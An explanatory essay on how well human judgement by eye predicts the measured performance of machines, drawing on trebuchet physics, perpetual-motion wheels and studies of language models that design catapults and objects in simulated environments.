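# Looking right and working right: human intuition about machines as a proxy for measured performance

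## What a design looks like it will do, what it scores and what it is for

People who design machines judge many of them by eye before testing any. An engineer predicts from a drawing or a model how well a machine will work, and often decides on that basis alone whether to build it, change it or drop it. This habit makes sense because looking takes less time and money than testing. But some machines fail their first trial despite looking sound, and others work very well even though they look absurd. Engineers have long asked how far intuition can stand in for a test. The question has come up again with computer programs that design machines, because somebody has to decide what those programs should aim for.

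In *Agentic Design of Compositional Machines*, Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025) had language models (programs that generate text) design catapults as lists of parts for Besiege, a video game about building medieval machines. One of the designs looks like a catapult and has a workable overall plan. Its one fault is the position of the container that holds the boulder, which keeps it from throwing the boulder out.

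The other is real. In *Launch*, Little, Goldthwaite and colleagues (2026) describe a machine they built from lumber, plywood and a gym barbell for the University of Rochester's pumpkin-throwing competition. An ordinary trebuchet, a medieval catapult driven by a falling weight, has a beam on a fixed axle, with the counterweight on the short end and a sling on the long end. The students chose a floating arm trebuchet instead. Its counterweight drops straight down a chute while the arm's axle rolls along a rail on wheels, so the arm seems to have no proper support. The straight drop wastes no energy on swinging the weight sideways. In the students' simulation, a 150 lb counterweight throws a 3 lb pumpkin 300 feet (91 m), but their test ground allowed only 100 feet, so they could not test the longer throws. Make:'s *Walking Arm Trebuchet* describes a closely related design, with fewer parts and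 less friction, that won its young builder a grand prize in competition.

*Judged performance* is how well a person expects a design to work after looking at it, before any test. *Measured performance* is the score the design gets in a simulation or physical test. *Intended purpose* is what people want the machine for, which the measured score may only partly capture. Neither team asked onlookers for a forecast, so it is an assumption, though an easy one to share, that people would expect the game catapult to work well and the floating arm to work badly. When measured, the floating arm performed well and the game catapult performed badly.

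A design can also score well on a measurement without serving its purpose. The Rochester competition sets target distances from 50 to 300 feet, and a pumpkin that lands more than 50 feet beyond the target scores zero. With the heavy counterweight, the floating arm would throw its farthest but score zero at the 50-foot target. The students need *robustness*, meaning that a design keeps its performance when conditions or dimensions change slightly. They tried release pins, the hooks that let the sling go, at 60, 70 and 80 degrees. With the two steeper pins, repeated throws typically landed within a few feet of each other. An onlooker who rejected the machine for its looks would therefore have rejected one that does much of what the competition requires, so judged performance can disagree with purpose too.

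Horsdal, Johnsen and Rasmussen (2025) found the same gap between score and purpose in *The swinging counterweight trebuchet*. They fitted a small trebuchet with rotation sensors and calculated the longest throw, ignoring air resistance, for balls of different mass. A 68.5 g tennis ball would go 62 m, and a 717 g metal pétanque ball would go 37 m. But the tennis ball carries only 23 of the 204 joules stored in the loaded machine, about 11%, while the pétanque ball carries 141 joules, or 69%. Because a siege engine is meant to damage a wall, they suggest multiplying range by energy at the target, and on that measure the pétanque ball scores more than three times as high. If the aim were to hit one particular stretch of wall, the spread of the shots would matter instead. Illumin, an engineering magazine at the University of Southern California, mentions a modern reconstruction that grouped its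 shots within a 6 m square at 180 m.

### Proxies, simulators and rewards

A *proxy* is a quantity people use in place of one that is harder to observe. Judged performance is a proxy for measured performance, which is in turn a proxy for the intended purpose. A design can therefore look right and score well but still not serve its intended purpose.

Much of the measuring happens in a *simulator*, a program that calculates how a machine would move under the laws of physics. Simulators leave things out. On VirtualTrebuchet's *User projects* page, the builder of a small model trebuchet reports a simulated throw of 15.2 m and a real one of 12 m, an overestimate of 27%. Horsdal and colleagues found a smaller overestimate. They calculated that their trebuchet would throw the heavy ball 39.5 m in air, but its longest throws on a flat field, with a stone of nearly the same mass, averaged 34.4 m.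 They attributed much of the difference to friction inside the machine, which the calculation ignored. A design that scores well only because of such an error or omission is called a *simulator exploit*.

Physical tests also have limits. At Rochester, shots with the 60-degree pin scattered widely, which the simulation had not predicted. Little and colleagues blame the short test range, where the machine never reached the energy this pin needs. They may be right, but only longer throws could confirm it. They plan to rely on a formula fitted to measured throws for aiming on competition day.

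An *objective* is the quantity a designer or a program tries to maximize. A *reward* is the number a learning program receives for each output, and training adjusts the program to increase it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set a catapult's reward to the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its distance, or to zero if the machine broke the rules. They also had to put a wall around the building area, because a machine could otherwise have gained distance by carrying the boulder forward or letting it roll instead of throwing it.

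### Correlation and the two errors

How good a proxy is depends first on its *correlation* with the thing it replaces. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and near 0 they show little or no straight-line trend. In the invented example below, a person marks five catapults out of ten by eye, and a test then measures how far each one throws. A mark of 6 or more counts as looking right, and a throw of 20 m or more counts as working.

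| Design | Mark by eye | Measured throw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 m | looks right, fails |
| B | 8 | 32 m | looks right, works |
| C | 6 | 22 m | looks right, works |
| D | 4 | 24 m | looks wrong, works |
| E | 3 | 0 m | looks wrong, fails |

The average mark is 6 and the average throw is 18 m. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each design's difference from the average mark by its difference from the average throw. Design B, for example, gives 2 × 14 = 28, and design A gives 3 × (−6) = −18. The five products add up to 52. We then divide by √(26 × 608), or about 126, where 26 is the sum of the squared differences for the marks and 608 is the sum for the throws. This scales the result to between −1 and 1 and gives a correlation of 0.41. In this example, judging by eye therefore predicts performance to some extent, although design A, which has the highest mark, comes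 fourth in the test. Without design A the correlation would be 0.82, which is a reason to be careful with correlations from a handful of machines.

Design A is a *false acceptance* because it looks right but fails when tested. Design D looks wrong but works, which makes it a *false rejection*. A stricter judge can reduce false acceptances only at the risk of more false rejections. If the pass mark rises from 6 to 7, design C becomes a second false rejection, and design A still passes.

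A false acceptance goes unnoticed until someone tests the design. Testing it in a simulator may take a few seconds, but building it in wood takes much more time and money. The Rochester students spent $540 on materials and valued their manufacturing labour at $11,100 and their development time at $10,900, at a notional $100 an hour. If nobody tests the machine before people rely on it, the mistake shows up as a failure in use.

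People are prone to this error with catapults because they can easily see the overall layout but not the decisive detail. Wolfram's *Optimizing the Counterweight Trebuchet*, an interactive simulation, identifies the angle of the sling at the moment of release as the most critical parameter for range. Even people with sensors and equations can get it wrong. Horsdal and colleagues calculated that the release hook should sit at 50 degrees for a stone of about 700 g, but the best setting in the field was 36 degrees. Their likely explanation is a delay of about 20 milliseconds before the stone comes free of its pouch, which a drawing would not show.

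When designers reject a good design because it looks wrong, they lose the better machine and usually never learn of it. If they test only what looks right to them, they will discover many of their false acceptances, because those designs fail the test, but almost none of their false rejections, because those designs are never tested. They may therefore come to trust their eye more than they should.

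The Aarhus trebuchet gives an idea of the size of the loss. Horsdal and colleagues built it on intuition, wanting a durable, safe engine. They later calculated an optimised machine that throws equally far and delivers the same energy. It is about a quarter larger, but its counterweight weighs 26 kg instead of 54, its beam weighs 2.2 kg instead of 4.9, and its ideal efficiency is 91% instead of 73%. The beam is also longer and much thinner, 4.9 cm across instead of 7.5. This worried the physicists enough that they calculated how far it would bend, and found it was a few millimetres. A builder going by looks could easily have called that beam too weak. The physicists did not build the lighter machine, so this is only a probable false rejection.

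### What "looks as if it works" means

*Perceived functionality* is how much a design looks to people as if it would do its job. It is close to judged performance, which is one person's forecast about a machine, but it is a property of the design across the people who look at it. People also confuse it with three other qualities: beauty (how pleasing a design is to look at), familiarity (how often the viewer has seen similar designs) and *legibility* (how easily a person can see what a machine is doing and why it works).

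A machine that looks as if it will work is often also beautiful, familiar and easy to understand, but these four qualities can occur separately. Visitors to a waterworks assume that a grey steel cabinet with unlabelled pipes does its job, even though it is plain, unfamiliar to most of them and impossible to follow. A polished steel sculpture with slowly turning arms may be beautiful without anyone expecting it to do work. A dented vending machine with a dead display is familiar, but people don't expect it to work. A child can follow every step of a contraption that uses marbles, strings and dominoes to switch on a lamp, and still expect it to fail. If a survey asks people whether a machine "looks good", their answers may reflect any of these four qualities.

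Looks are sometimes part of a design's purpose. Australian Aviation's *In the eye of the beholder* points out that manufacturers deliberately make most business jets handsome, because the buyer is often a rich individual or a company pilot who cares how the aircraft looks. The customer is paying partly for beauty, whether or not it helps the jet fly better.

### Three uses of judgement by eye

A person can look at a single design and forecast its result. The forecast is good if it is close to the measured figure, so someone who overestimates every throw by 27% is a poor forecaster.

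The same person would be a perfect judge for choosing among finished designs, because the choice depends only on which design ranks first, and a constant overestimate doesn't change the ranking. Expectations can be right about large differences and wrong about small ones. Levert (2022), in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, modelled three throwing machines: a plain seesaw, the mangonel or traction trebuchet, and the counterweight trebuchet. Levert expected the mangonel and the trebuchet to outrange the seesaw, and both threw about six times as far. But the trebuchet's range was slightly shorter than the mangonel's, which was a surprise. The expectation may not have come from looks, but anyone choosing by it would have avoided the seesaw and then picked the wrong one of the other two.

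A design process can also use human intuition as the target it optimises. People, or a program trained to imitate them, score how well each design seems to work, and the process keeps changing the design to raise that score. The judgement therefore shapes the machines, whereas in forecasting or choosing the machines exist before anyone judges them. If a thicker frame or a tidier outline raises the score without improving the throw, the process will produce thick frames and tidy outlines. A correlation between score and performance measured on ordinary designs, which selection alone can weaken, may then no longer hold for the new ones. Good results in forecasting or choosing are therefore weak evidence that human intuition is safe to optimise.

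Zhang and colleagues come close to this third use. They argue that if machines generated by language models are to be both effective and visually intuitive, rewards must cover task performance, stability and other factors that shape how people perceive functionality. Adding these factors to the score would make it part of the machine's purpose to make sense to a human viewer.

### "If it looks right, it flies right"

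Engineers have a saying, "if it looks right it flies right". Australian Aviation calls it an old maxim and finds some truth in it, while discussing a Dassault jet that had not yet flown. Its origin seems to be unknown. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's *“If it looks good, it flies good” (aviation adage)*, a collection of dated quotations, is a 1968 classified advertisement for a $1,500 light aircraft that "looks good & flies good", which is more a sales pitch than a maxim. Neil Armstrong was already calling it an old saying in 1969, and in 1976 a passenger on Concorde attributed it to the Second World War.

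Armstrong brought up the saying that whatever looks right will fly right when describing the Apollo lunar module, which flew very well although he thought it was probably the ugliest flying machine anyone had designed. He called it the exception to the rule, but only a false acceptance, a handsome aircraft that flies badly, could refute the saying. The lunar module, an ugly craft that flew well, is a false rejection. It does refute the version by the French aircraft maker Marcel Dassault. *Dassault celebrates 60 years of Falcon business jets* (Dassault Aviation, 2023) quotes him: "For an aircraft to fly well, it must be beautiful."

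Probably few engineers meant either version to hold without exception. A looser claim is more worth testing, namely that machines which look right tend to work, often enough for their looks to replace a test. Aircraft may be a favourable case for this claim because struts and bumps add drag in air, so a smooth shape both looks good and flies better. The lunar module flew only in a vacuum, so a smooth skin would not have helped it fly.

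## Machines built by language models in the game Besiege

The game catapult with the misplaced boulder container came from BesiegeField, a test environment in which language models build machines from Besiege parts and the game's physics determines how well the machines work. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), first published as *Agentic Design of Compositional Machines*, describes the environment. BesiegeField is useful for comparing looks with performance because every working design yields both a picture that anyone can judge and a score that doesn't depend on opinion.

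### How a model writes a machine and how the game scores it

In BesiegeField, a model builds a machine by writing a list of construction steps that begins with a fixed starting block. Each later step names a type of part, gives it a number, and states which existing part it attaches to and on which face. Zhang and colleagues call the result a construction tree, because nearly every part has one parent and all parts trace back to the starting block. A spring has two parents because it attaches at both ends. The game calculates each part's position from its parent, the chosen face and the attachment rule for that type of part, so the model gives no coordinates. A wrong entry for one part therefore also displaces everything built onto that part.

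This format suits language models better than listing the position of every part. When the researchers asked five models for such a list, three of them (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout) produced no readable files in eight attempts each.

The models can choose from 27 of the game's parts, including logs, braces, hinges, wheels, springs, heavy ballast blocks, motors that turn whatever is attached to them, a container and the boulder. Every part keeps its standard size, and the powered parts run on preset controls. A model therefore has to put the parts in the right places, because it can't make up for a bad arrangement by speeding up a catapult's motor.

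A program then checks the machine twice before running it. The text must describe a complete tree in which every parent exists, and the parts must fit together in the game without illegal attachments or severe overlaps. A machine that passes both checks is *valid*. The game simulates it under gravity and records the position, orientation, speed and condition of every part. When Zhang and colleagues train a model, its reward is

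R = V × P,

where V is 1 for a valid machine and 0 for any other, and P is its performance at the task. For a car, P is the distance the starting block travels in the required direction. For a catapult, P is height times distance, as before, and V is 1 only if the boulder also rises above 3 m. A boulder that reaches 5 m and travels 12 m earns 60 points, while one that skims along at 2.5 m for 40 m earns nothing. Like the wall around the building area, the height threshold is there to make sure that the machine really throws. For the comparisons of ready-made models below, Zhang and colleagues measure throws by horizontal distance, and height enters only in training.

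Rewarding height multiplied by distance favors a steeper throw than rewarding distance alone. Without air resistance, a boulder launched from the ground at speed v and angle θ rises to v² sin²θ / 2g and lands v² sin 2θ / g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Distance is greatest at 45 degrees, but the product is proportional to sin³θ cos θ, which is greatest where tan²θ = 3, at 60 degrees. The steeper throw lands 13% closer but earns 30% more reward. Someone who only wanted range would prefer the lower-scoring machine, so even this carefully constrained measurement is a proxy for what a catapult's owner might want.

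### Appearance and performance

In a short appendix on appearance and performance, Zhang and colleagues report that some machines match human intuition but fail in simulation because of subtle geometric or mechanical faults. Others look odd but score highly by exploiting the game's physics, which may mean using a sound principle or only a quirk of the simulator. A person judging by appearance would wrongly accept the first kind and wrongly reject the second. A figure illustrates both with catapults designed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, showing a picture of each machine followed by a time-lapse view of its throw from above.

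The figure shows that a machine's looks can be misleading about whether it works, but it supports no stronger claim. Zhang and colleagues chose the examples, and they probably knew the result of each throw when they described how the machine looked. They report no ratings by onlookers and no correlation between looks and scores, and they do not say how many machines of each kind they found. The same figure could come from a collection in which looks mislead for one machine in a hundred or for half of them. They conclude only that simulation should decide the score.

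*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for a similar gap in generated video. People rated 119 clips of robots whose prompts stated a property that the opening picture did not show, such as tea as thick as molasses. Of the 47 clips that looked physically plausible, 34 did not reflect the property, and 15 of the 28 that reflected it looked implausible.

### Why a plausible catapult fails to throw

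The catapult with the misplaced container, also a Gemini design, is the most instructive of the Besiege examples because Zhang and colleagues got it to launch its boulder with a small manual change. The original and repaired versions differ only in details of placement. An onlooker would probably give them nearly the same mark, but only the repaired one throws, so that mark would be badly wrong for one of them.

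Other faults can be even harder to see. If a model attaches the container to the frame instead of the throwing arm, the container can look correctly placed in a still picture but stay behind when the arm swings. The construction tree determines which parts move together, and the picture doesn't show it. Orientation errors can also be hard to spot. A motor turns its load around its own axis, so a motor mounted a quarter turn off can swing the arm sideways instead of up and over. A missing support may be easier to notice, but judging whether the remaining frame will hold requires some idea of the forces during the throw, when the arm is moving fast and the load is far from the base.

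Zhang and colleagues found that machines built by Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had parts attached to the wrong parent part or facing the wrong way. They also found faulty plans, such as ones that relied on mistaken physics or left out an essential part. Sometimes the plan was sound, but the model built something else.

To separate planning from building, the researchers gave other models Gemini's design plans to build from. The resulting machines looked more like catapults and often performed better, but a clear gap to Gemini remained. A better plan gives a machine the outline of a catapult, but whether it throws still depends on attachments and angles that the plan leaves open. A recognisable outline is therefore weak evidence that a machine works, at least when the designs come from models trained on a lot of text about catapults.

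In a separate test, these models were poor at locating the parts they had listed. Zhang and colleagues gave them construction trees of invalid machines and asked which parts overlapped. Gemini found 42% of the overlapping pairs, Qwen3-Coder found 21%, and Claude Opus 4 found 4%. People might spot many of these overlaps at once in a rendered picture, so the models' mistakes are not a guide to what people would miss. The mistakes do explain how a model can build a bad catapult after describing a good one.

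### Critique alone and revision after simulation

BesiegeField also allows a comparison between judging a design and testing it. In the main workflow, one copy of a language model divides the machine into modules, and other copies build them, aiming for eight complete candidates. An "inspector" then reads each finished design and lists likely faults, such as a missing support or an unbalanced weight. A "refiner" uses this critique to revise the design before the machine is simulated. The game then simulates the machine and reports how far and how high the boulder went, along with its position every fifth of a second. The model can also retrieve other data, such as the speed of one part during the throw. The refiner then revises the machine again, over several rounds.

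The inspector is a program that reads a machine's parts list, doing roughly what an engineer does when looking over a drawing. The table gives the average catapult score of the valid machines at each stage for three models. Doubao Seed 1.6 is a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

| Model | Valid machines | First design | After critique alone | After simulation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
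| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8.49 | 8.18 | 15.73 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 5.21 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 3 | 4.34 | 0.31 | 4.62 |

Critique barely changed the average score of Gemini's machines, while simulation feedback nearly doubled it. Qwen3-Coder's machines started with a very low score and improved after critique, but they gained four times as much from simulation feedback. Doubao's machines nearly stopped working after critique, and simulation feedback then raised their score to slightly above where it started.

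Zhang and colleagues also ran the revision step without an inspector, and Doubao's average was 0.47, almost as low as with one. The damage seems to come from altering a working machine without testing the result, rather than from bad advice by the inspector. Gemini's average fell to 5.67 without an inspector, so its inspector's critique prevented most of the loss that revision alone would have caused.

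Critique helped more in some cases. In a simpler workflow, where one model designs the whole machine without dividing it into modules, Gemini's catapults improved from an average of 6.13 to 8.10 after critique and to 11.08 after simulation. On the car task, critique raised Claude Opus 4's average from 2.96 to 36.18, and revision after simulation then lowered it to 26.59. A car may be easier to correct without simulation, since it mostly needs wheels that point the right way and a body that stays up, whereas a catapult depends on when and where the boulder leaves the arm. Each average comes from only a few machines (three for the Claude cars), so small differences between them mean little.

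Two further experiments indicate that most of Gemini's gain after simulation came from learning how the throw went wrong, rather than from luck and keeping the best of many revised machines. When the search picked a valid revision at random in each round instead of the highest-scoring one, the average still reached 15.02. When the refiner received only the score, without any account of what the machine had done, the average was 9.68. However, o3 did slightly better with the score alone.

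Zhang and colleagues later added Codex 5.5, a programming agent from OpenAI, and let one version of it look at images of its machines. Codex built better cars than Gemini from the start, averaging 44.21 against Gemini's 27.85, but much worse catapults. After simulation feedback, the version with images averaged 5.92 on catapults and the version without them averaged 1.40. Chance could account for much of this difference, so it is weak evidence that seeing a machine helps to repair it. Only three machines contribute to the higher average, and the version with images was already ahead after the first stage, 1.44 to 0.25, when neither version had used an image.

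### How people built the same machines

For comparison, the researchers recruited 57 people without selecting them for engineering skill. Each watched a ten-minute introduction, practised for twenty minutes and then had up to 90 minutes to build either a catapult or a vehicle that carries a large stone, thinking aloud as they worked. Their catapults outperformed the language models' on average, and their vehicles did about as well. The models scored far below what the game allows. On the carrying task, an experienced Besiege player averaged 88.8, against 32.6 for Gemini.

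Participants often found it hard to predict what a moving mechanism would do before they ran it, especially when building catapults. People who understood the general idea still struggled to foresee how the position of the motor, the pivot or the load would affect the boulder's path. The same details spoiled many of the models' catapults. Even people who had placed every part themselves had this difficulty, so someone glancing at a finished machine would have little advantage.

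The researchers report that people mispredicted their machines' behaviour less often than the models did, but they measured the two in different ways. For people, they searched questionnaires and recordings for someone who expected a machine to work and changed their mind after a failed run. For models, they searched the written output for words such as "stable" or "succeed", followed at the next stage by words such as "fail" or "crash". A model that habitually writes optimistically would score badly however well it understood mechanics. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to rate other people's designs by eye, so the study can't supply the correlation that the appearance figure lacks.

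People also moved between planning, quick trials and larger redesigns, and sometimes abandoned a mechanism altogether, while the models tended to keep their first mechanism and patch it. Half of the participants received a design plan written by Gemini, without being told where it came from. In interviews and questionnaires, participants without the plan mentioned an average of 2.18 kinds of mechanism, such as a slingshot or a pulley, and those with the plan mentioned 1.55. One of the 28 people without the plan named no specific mechanism, compared with eight of the 29 who had it. A plausible plan seems to have discouraged people from thinking of alternatives, but the evidence is indirect, because a keyword count of what people said afterwards may miss ideas they considered and dropped.

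### Training a model on the score

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards, so the measured score can shape the designs directly. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They first trained the model to imitate 9,982 valid machines that Gemini had designed, together with Gemini's written plans. This step matters because a model that almost never builds a valid machine gets almost no rewards to learn from. They then had the model generate machines for 400 rounds, adjusting it after each round towards the designs that had scored best.

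The researchers compared 50 machines from the original model with 50 from the fully trained one. The best catapult score rose from 2.41 to 7.14 and the best car score from 19.10 to 45.72. The averages rose much less, from 0.06 to 0.14 for catapults and from 4.97 to 5.05 for cars, and 11 of the 50 catapults were valid in each sample. Training produced a few much better machines among many that still failed. That may be enough for a designer if testing is easy enough to find the good one, but each best score comes from a single machine out of 50 and would vary between samples.

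Training mostly refined mechanisms the model already used. The model's later designs had shifted parts, corrected orientations and added supports, but rarely a different way of throwing. The researchers measured variety by counting the changes needed to turn one machine's construction tree into another's. In a training run that skipped the imitation step, pairs of catapults differed by about 10.9 changes after 40 rounds and by 2.4 after 400. Catapults made by human players differed by 15.7.

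The corrections that earned more reward were mostly ones an onlooker would miss, so a catapult designed after training may look much like one designed before it but throw several times as far. Training was less suited to finding machines that look wrong but work, because an unusual mechanism has to appear before it can earn a reward, and the model's designs became more uniform as training went on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that future methods should reward structural variety as well as performance.

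### Appearance and operation in newer models

Most of the models in the Besiege experiments date from 2025. For more recent ones, the best comparison is *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 30 systems on 200 objects, from furniture and Lego models to laboratory instruments and a robotic arm. Each system receives an object's name and a reference picture, and must return a structure made of separate parts. The general-purpose models also specify joints, materials and an order of assembly. *LMBuild* scores the results from 0 to 100 on twelve measures. Three cover soundness, which means whether the parts connect, avoid running into each other and form a stable object. Two cover appearance, which means how attractive the object is and how closely it matches the reference. Another measure, operability, is how far the object can serve its purpose when a simulator moves its parts.

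| System | Connected | Free of collisions | Stable | Attractive | Matches reference | Operable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.0 | 95.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8 | 95.7 | 84.0 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.4 | 97.4 | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 20.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 70.6 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.7 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 10.5 |

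The strongest models now build objects that hold together and look reasonably like the real thing, but the highest operability score, from Claude Opus 5, is 22.1. Joints are a large part of the problem, and no system scored above 42.7 for joints and movement. An office chair whose seat can't turn looks the same in a picture as one whose seat can. The gap between appearance and joints is widest for a version of Cube3D, an object generator from the games company Roblox, combined with a separate program that adds joints. It scored 82.2 for attractiveness, the highest of any system, and 3.8 for joints.

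Appearance is still informative. Across the 19 general-purpose language models in the test, the correlation between the marks for attractiveness and operability is about 0.95, so attractiveness alone would separate the strong models from the weak ones almost perfectly. It would not identify the model with the highest mark for operability, which is Claude Opus 5, because GPT-6 Astra has the highest mark for attractiveness. The correlation also concerns averages over many objects. Better models improve on both measures, which can produce a high correlation between models even if the more attractive chairs built by any one model work no better than its other chairs. The marks for attractiveness also measure beauty rather than how functional an object looks, and Liu and colleagues score the objects with geometric checks, simulations and AI models that interpret images, not with a panel of people.

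Liu and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the objects. Letting the models revise their work over three rounds raised the marks by only about 2% overall. After each round, the models received pictures of the object from six sides and a list of faults such as collisions, loose parts and missing joints. Describing the required functions in the prompt helped much more, adding 12.0 points to operability. The small gain from revision contrasts with Gemini's catapults, which improved greatly after simulation. One likely reason is that the Besiege models learned what their machine did when it ran, whereas the feedback in LMBuild describes how the object is put together. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that further rounds mainly gave their models more attempts, because the models could already inspect the object while building it.

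## Awkward designs that work and familiar designs that do not

The Besiege catapults failed because of small faults that are hard to see in a picture. Physicists have worked out why people misjudge some older machines, and the cause is often the feature people notice first.

### The overbalanced wheel

An overbalanced wheel carries movable weights around its rim. The inventor expects the weights to swing outwards on the side going down and inwards on the side going up, so that the descending side always has more leverage and the wheel never stops. In *Self-oscillation*, Jenkins (2011) finds early versions in the work of the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the 12th century and the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt in the 13th. People still build them. A retired mechanic put one up outside his home in France, which Jenkins considers notable only because it is big enough for the wind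 to turn.

The turning effect of a weight, its *moment*, is its weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the axle. In a wheel that the Marquess of Worcester conceived around 1640, the weights on the right always hang farther out than those on the left, so the right side seems bound to win. But as Jenkins points out, the wheel has a resting position in which only 18 of its 40 weights hang on the right. Two hang in line with the centre and 20 hang on the left. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each weight has a mass of 1 kg and that the average distance is 1.0 m on the right and 0.9 m on the left. The two moments are then

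- right: 18 × 9.8 × 1.0 = 176 newton metres
- left: 20 × 9.8 × 0.9 = 176 newton metres

and the wheel stays where it is.

A better design could not remove the two extra weights on the left, because each weight has to climb exactly as far as it falls. On a long arm it covers that height in a smaller part of a turn, so at any moment there are fewer weights on the long-armed side. A push doesn't help either. After the wheel turns 9 degrees, a fortieth of a turn, every weight hangs where its neighbour hung before. The weights are no lower overall, so gravity has done no net work, and friction gradually uses up the energy of the push.

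In another version the weights slide along the spokes, so each side can have the same number of weights. A full turn yields no net energy. Take a 1 kg weight that stays 1 m from the axle on the way down and 0.5 m from it on the way up. It releases 19.6 joules as it falls 2 m, and climbing 1 m on the other side takes 9.8 joules. The other 9.8 joules go into sliding the weight along the spoke. It has to rise half a metre at the bottom, from 1 m below the axle to 0.5 m below it, and another half a metre at the top, from 0.5 m above to 1 m above. Each move takes 4.9 joules.

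The wheel's visible imbalance misleads people. They compare the arms in a single position, where one side does have the longer arms, but the wheel can run only if it gains energy over a whole turn.

Even a demonstration may not settle whether a machine works as claimed, because observers can see it move without seeing what powers it. In the early 18th century the German inventor Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, showed scientists and politicians a wheel supposedly turned by gravity alone, with a casing over the mechanism. Competent observers could find no fraud, and Bessler destroyed the wheel in 1727. Rupert Gould, a naval officer who studied the case two centuries later, believed the witnesses who said that the wheel turned, but concluded that something other than gravity must have powered it.

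### Trebuchets with a familiar outline

Villard also drew a trebuchet, and his ground plan is sound enough to build from. According to *Trebuchet* (Saimre, 2006), the Danish scholar Peter Vemming Hansen used it for the base of a reconstruction and took the rest from 19th-century drawings. With a 2,000 kg counterweight, the machine threw a 15 kg cement ball 168 m, and almost all of its first 120 shots succeeded.

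Other builders got the outline right and still failed. A medieval chronicle describes how Russians besieging the fort of Holm in 1206 made a small machine like the Germans', which threw its stones backwards and wounded many of their own men. Saimre blames the hook that holds the loose end of the sling. If its length or curve is wrong, the sling can open too early and send the stone backwards or straight up. *The Trebuchet* (Chevedden, Eigenbrod and colleagues, 1995) describes a similar failure at the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, where Hernán Cortés was running out of ammunition and had a trebuchet built over several days. The first stone went straight up, came down on the machine and smashed it. Someone who had seen a working trebuchet would probably have recognised both machines and trusted them.

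A machine's size can also be a poor guide to its performance. In the 19th century Captain Favé built a trebuchet for Emperor Napoleon III with a beam 10.3 m long and a counterweight of 4,500 kg. But he put the axle only 30 cm from the weighted end, so the counterweight could drop only about half a metre. The energy available for a throw is the counterweight's mass times g times the height of its drop, which for Favé's machine is 4,500 × 9.8 × 0.5, or about 22 kilojoules. Hansen's much lighter counterweight drops 1.84 m, providing about 36 kilojoules. Favé's machine did throw a 24-pound cannonball 175 m, slightly farther than Hansen's throw, but the ball was about a quarter lighter than Hansen's projectile, and the frame gave way after four shots.

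Saimre gives the usual ratio of the short arm to the long arm as between 1:4 and 1:5. Favé's machine had a ratio of 1:33, which ruined it. In a later paper written alone, Horsdal calculated that a large engine inspired by Villard's drawings, with a ratio of about 1:7.5, should throw a 100 kg stone 435 m through air with an efficiency above 90%. Unusual proportions seem to suit this engine, so they are poor evidence of whether a machine will work.

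An experienced observer can do better by checking particular relations between parts. Saimre inspected a trebuchet at the Varbola hillfort in Estonia, estimated the arm lengths by sight and calculated that the machine reached only 22% of the range its stored energy would allow. He also noticed that the sling was much shorter than the long arm, although the two should be about equal, and suggested lengthening the sling.

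An onlooker can judge a trebuchet quite well by eye, but only after it has thrown something, because the most useful visible sign is how the beam moves after the shot. The beam of a well-tuned trebuchet almost stops once the stone has left, while that of a badly tuned one keeps swinging with energy that should have gone into the stone. Horsdal and colleagues recorded the same pattern with sensors fitted to their trebuchet. The beam and counterweight swung most after a shot with no projectile, slightly less after one with a tennis ball, and far less after one with a heavy pétanque ball.

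### A trebuchet on wheels

Wheels can make a trebuchet shoot farther, even though a machine that hurls heavy stones seems to need a firm base. When Neel, who was building trebuchets for the American television series NOVA (2000), put wheels on his second prototype, it shot about a third farther than the fixed version, which surprised nearly everyone. Many medieval drawings show trebuchets with wheels. NOVA's *Wheels/No Wheels* (2000) explains that modern engineers first assumed the wheels were for moving and aiming the machine, but the largest trebuchets were too heavy to roll on medieval roads.

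The reason is the path of the counterweight. If the frame can't move and the counterweight is rigidly fixed to the beam, the counterweight travels in a circle around the axle, so it wastes energy on horizontal motion, which the chute of the floating arm trebuchet prevents. If the machine is on free-rolling wheels, the ground exerts almost no horizontal force on it, so its total horizontal momentum stays close to zero. When the heavy counterweight moves one way, the lighter frame rolls the other way, and the counterweight falls more nearly straight. Near release, the counterweight is swinging away from the target, so the frame is rolling towards the target and its speed adds to the stone's. Wheels also keep the machine from rearing up and slamming back down, as a fixed one does.

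Karlsson (2018), in *The Trebuchet*, a student report from Karlstad University, calculates the gain for a simple model with no sling. The counterweight has a mass of 10,000 kg, the beam 2,000 kg and the stone 100 kg, and the arms are 8 m and 4 m long. Karlsson finds that wheels raise the launch speed by about 20%, a figure that corresponds to releasing the stone with the arm at 45 degrees. This is too low for the model, because the derivation halves one of the energy terms by mistake. The correct equation for the arm's speed of rotation ω is

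½ (I − A² sin²θ / m) ω² = energy released by the fall,

where θ is the arm's angle to the horizontal and m is the total mass, 12,100 kg. I is the resistance of the beam and its loads to turning, 198,400 kg m², and A measures how unevenly the mass lies about the axle, here 35,200 kg m. With a fixed frame, the second term in the bracket disappears. With wheels, it reduces the bracket to 147,200 at 45 degrees, so the same energy turns the arm 16% faster. Together with the forward motion of the frame, this raises the launch speed by about 39%. Karlsson's figure includes only the forward motion and misses the benefit of the straighter fall.

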